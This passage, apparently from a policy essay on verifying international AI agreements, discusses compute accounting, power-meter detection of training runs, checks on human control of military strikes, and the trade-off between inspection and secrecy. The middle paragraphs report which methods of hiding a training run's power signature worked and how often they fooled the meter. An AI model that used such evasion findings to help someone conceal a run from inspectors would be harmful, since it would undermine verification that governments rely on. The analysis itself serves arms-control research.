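The inspectors would then add up what the chips had done. In 30 days, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the operator could prove what happened in 90 per cent of them, the rest would be enough for about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is twice a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, and five months at that rate would be enough to break a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. Honest operators would also struggle to reconcile the figures, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations on paper but uses 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice.

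A power meter could help show whether the unexplained hours went into training. Chips that train a model together calculate for a moment and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

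They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of runs. Small models also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to learn the same amount. If these results hold in a real data centre, which nobody has yet shown, the meter would be about as good as the strong search in the earlier probability example. Other work with a similar rhythm would sometimes set off a false alarm, so a rival should ask questions before making an accusation.

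The meter works only where inspectors have installed it. If it detected 87 per cent of violators at declared sites, but the search for hidden sites detected only 20 per cent, a well-informed cheat would build a hidden site. Early nuclear inspections had the same weakness.

A rival could therefore have good reason to believe that no very large run was under way at known sites, and somewhat less reason to believe this of the country as a whole. Its confidence would fall over time, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely this way, but they think checks on the most advanced models could give governments time to prepare before others catch up.

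### "People will decide on major strikes"

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) objects that AI lacks the physical measurements nuclear inspectors rely on. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Any trained expert could check the reading. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will not do something harmful, and methods for examining a model's internals do not yet give results that all experts accept.

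The objection is too broad when applied to training runs, since their power use can also be physically measured. It is correct about a promise that people will decide on major strikes, because a weapon's power use and chip count don't show who gives the order.

The other methods also have trouble checking whether a person controls a weapon. Satellites are no help, and a register of large data centres would miss a drone's software, which may need only a few chips. Foreigners cannot buy the weapon and test it. Inspectors could read the code, but their findings would hold only until the next update. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to build civilian and military systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. That might reveal which systems are weapons, but not whether a person controls them.

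Tamper-proof devices might one day do better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers attaching them to the chips in military drones to verify how the drones make decisions. It calls the idea "still quite speculative" and notes that if the devices could only observe, a government could stop the checks and break its promise at any moment. The government could therefore break its promise during a war, when the promise would matter.

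The best remaining source is people, such as officers or a defector who could describe how crews really train. Observers could also watch the approval step at an exercise, though the host would choose which exercise they saw. A government could also keep sealed, dated records of who approved each strike and open one after a disputed incident. The record might show that an officer approved the strike, but not whether the officer had time to think.

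### What a check gives away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than any finding from seismology, and both sides worried that inspectors could spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that most needed inspectors.

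The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this tension to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will not limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is complying. But the access that proves compliance can also show the inspecting state where to attack in a later war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they may fail to reach a deal that both would otherwise prefer.

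Daley argues that verifying AI agreements creates a self-reinforcing problem. Giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets, but limiting their access leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand still more access. Better AI tools help inspectors find violations, but also help them work out things they were never supposed to learn.

A power meter can reveal training through the rhythm of its readings, but that rhythm also depends on the size of the model, the hardware and the way the chips are connected, so an analyst with good software might learn about those too. The operator could ask for a meter that takes readings less often to protect these secrets, but Kimpson and colleagues found that their method needs at least two readings a second. A slower meter would miss more training, which would give politicians who distrusted the other side a reason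 to ask for inspectors inside the building.

A rival can check a declaration without seeing the evidence behind it. Baker and colleagues describe a small data centre in which the verifier supplies and guards the chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. The developer puts in its model and code, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Some declarations are also less sensitive than they seem. A list of data centres reveals far less than a copy of a model, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

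This reply is convincing for routine checks if each side can be sure that the other has not tampered with the equipment, though Scher and Thiergart call a jointly trusted data centre "a tall order". It is less convincing when a check fails. A "fail" result with no details could mean cheating, a broken sensor or a badly written rule, and the accused government could clear itself only by revealing more. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, then using more intrusive checks or even pausing the chips. Most of these steps would reveal more than the original test, so private checks may only delay Daley's problem.

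He adds that monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead in AI to become permanent. A government that believed it was about to gain a lasting advantage would have little reason to let its rival monitor it.

An army could hardly prove that it was keeping the promise about major strikes without revealing secrets. To prove that people are in control, it would have to show how long its operators take to decide, how often they overrule the system and when they let it act alone. An enemy planning an attack would use that information to time it so that the operators had too few seconds to respond.
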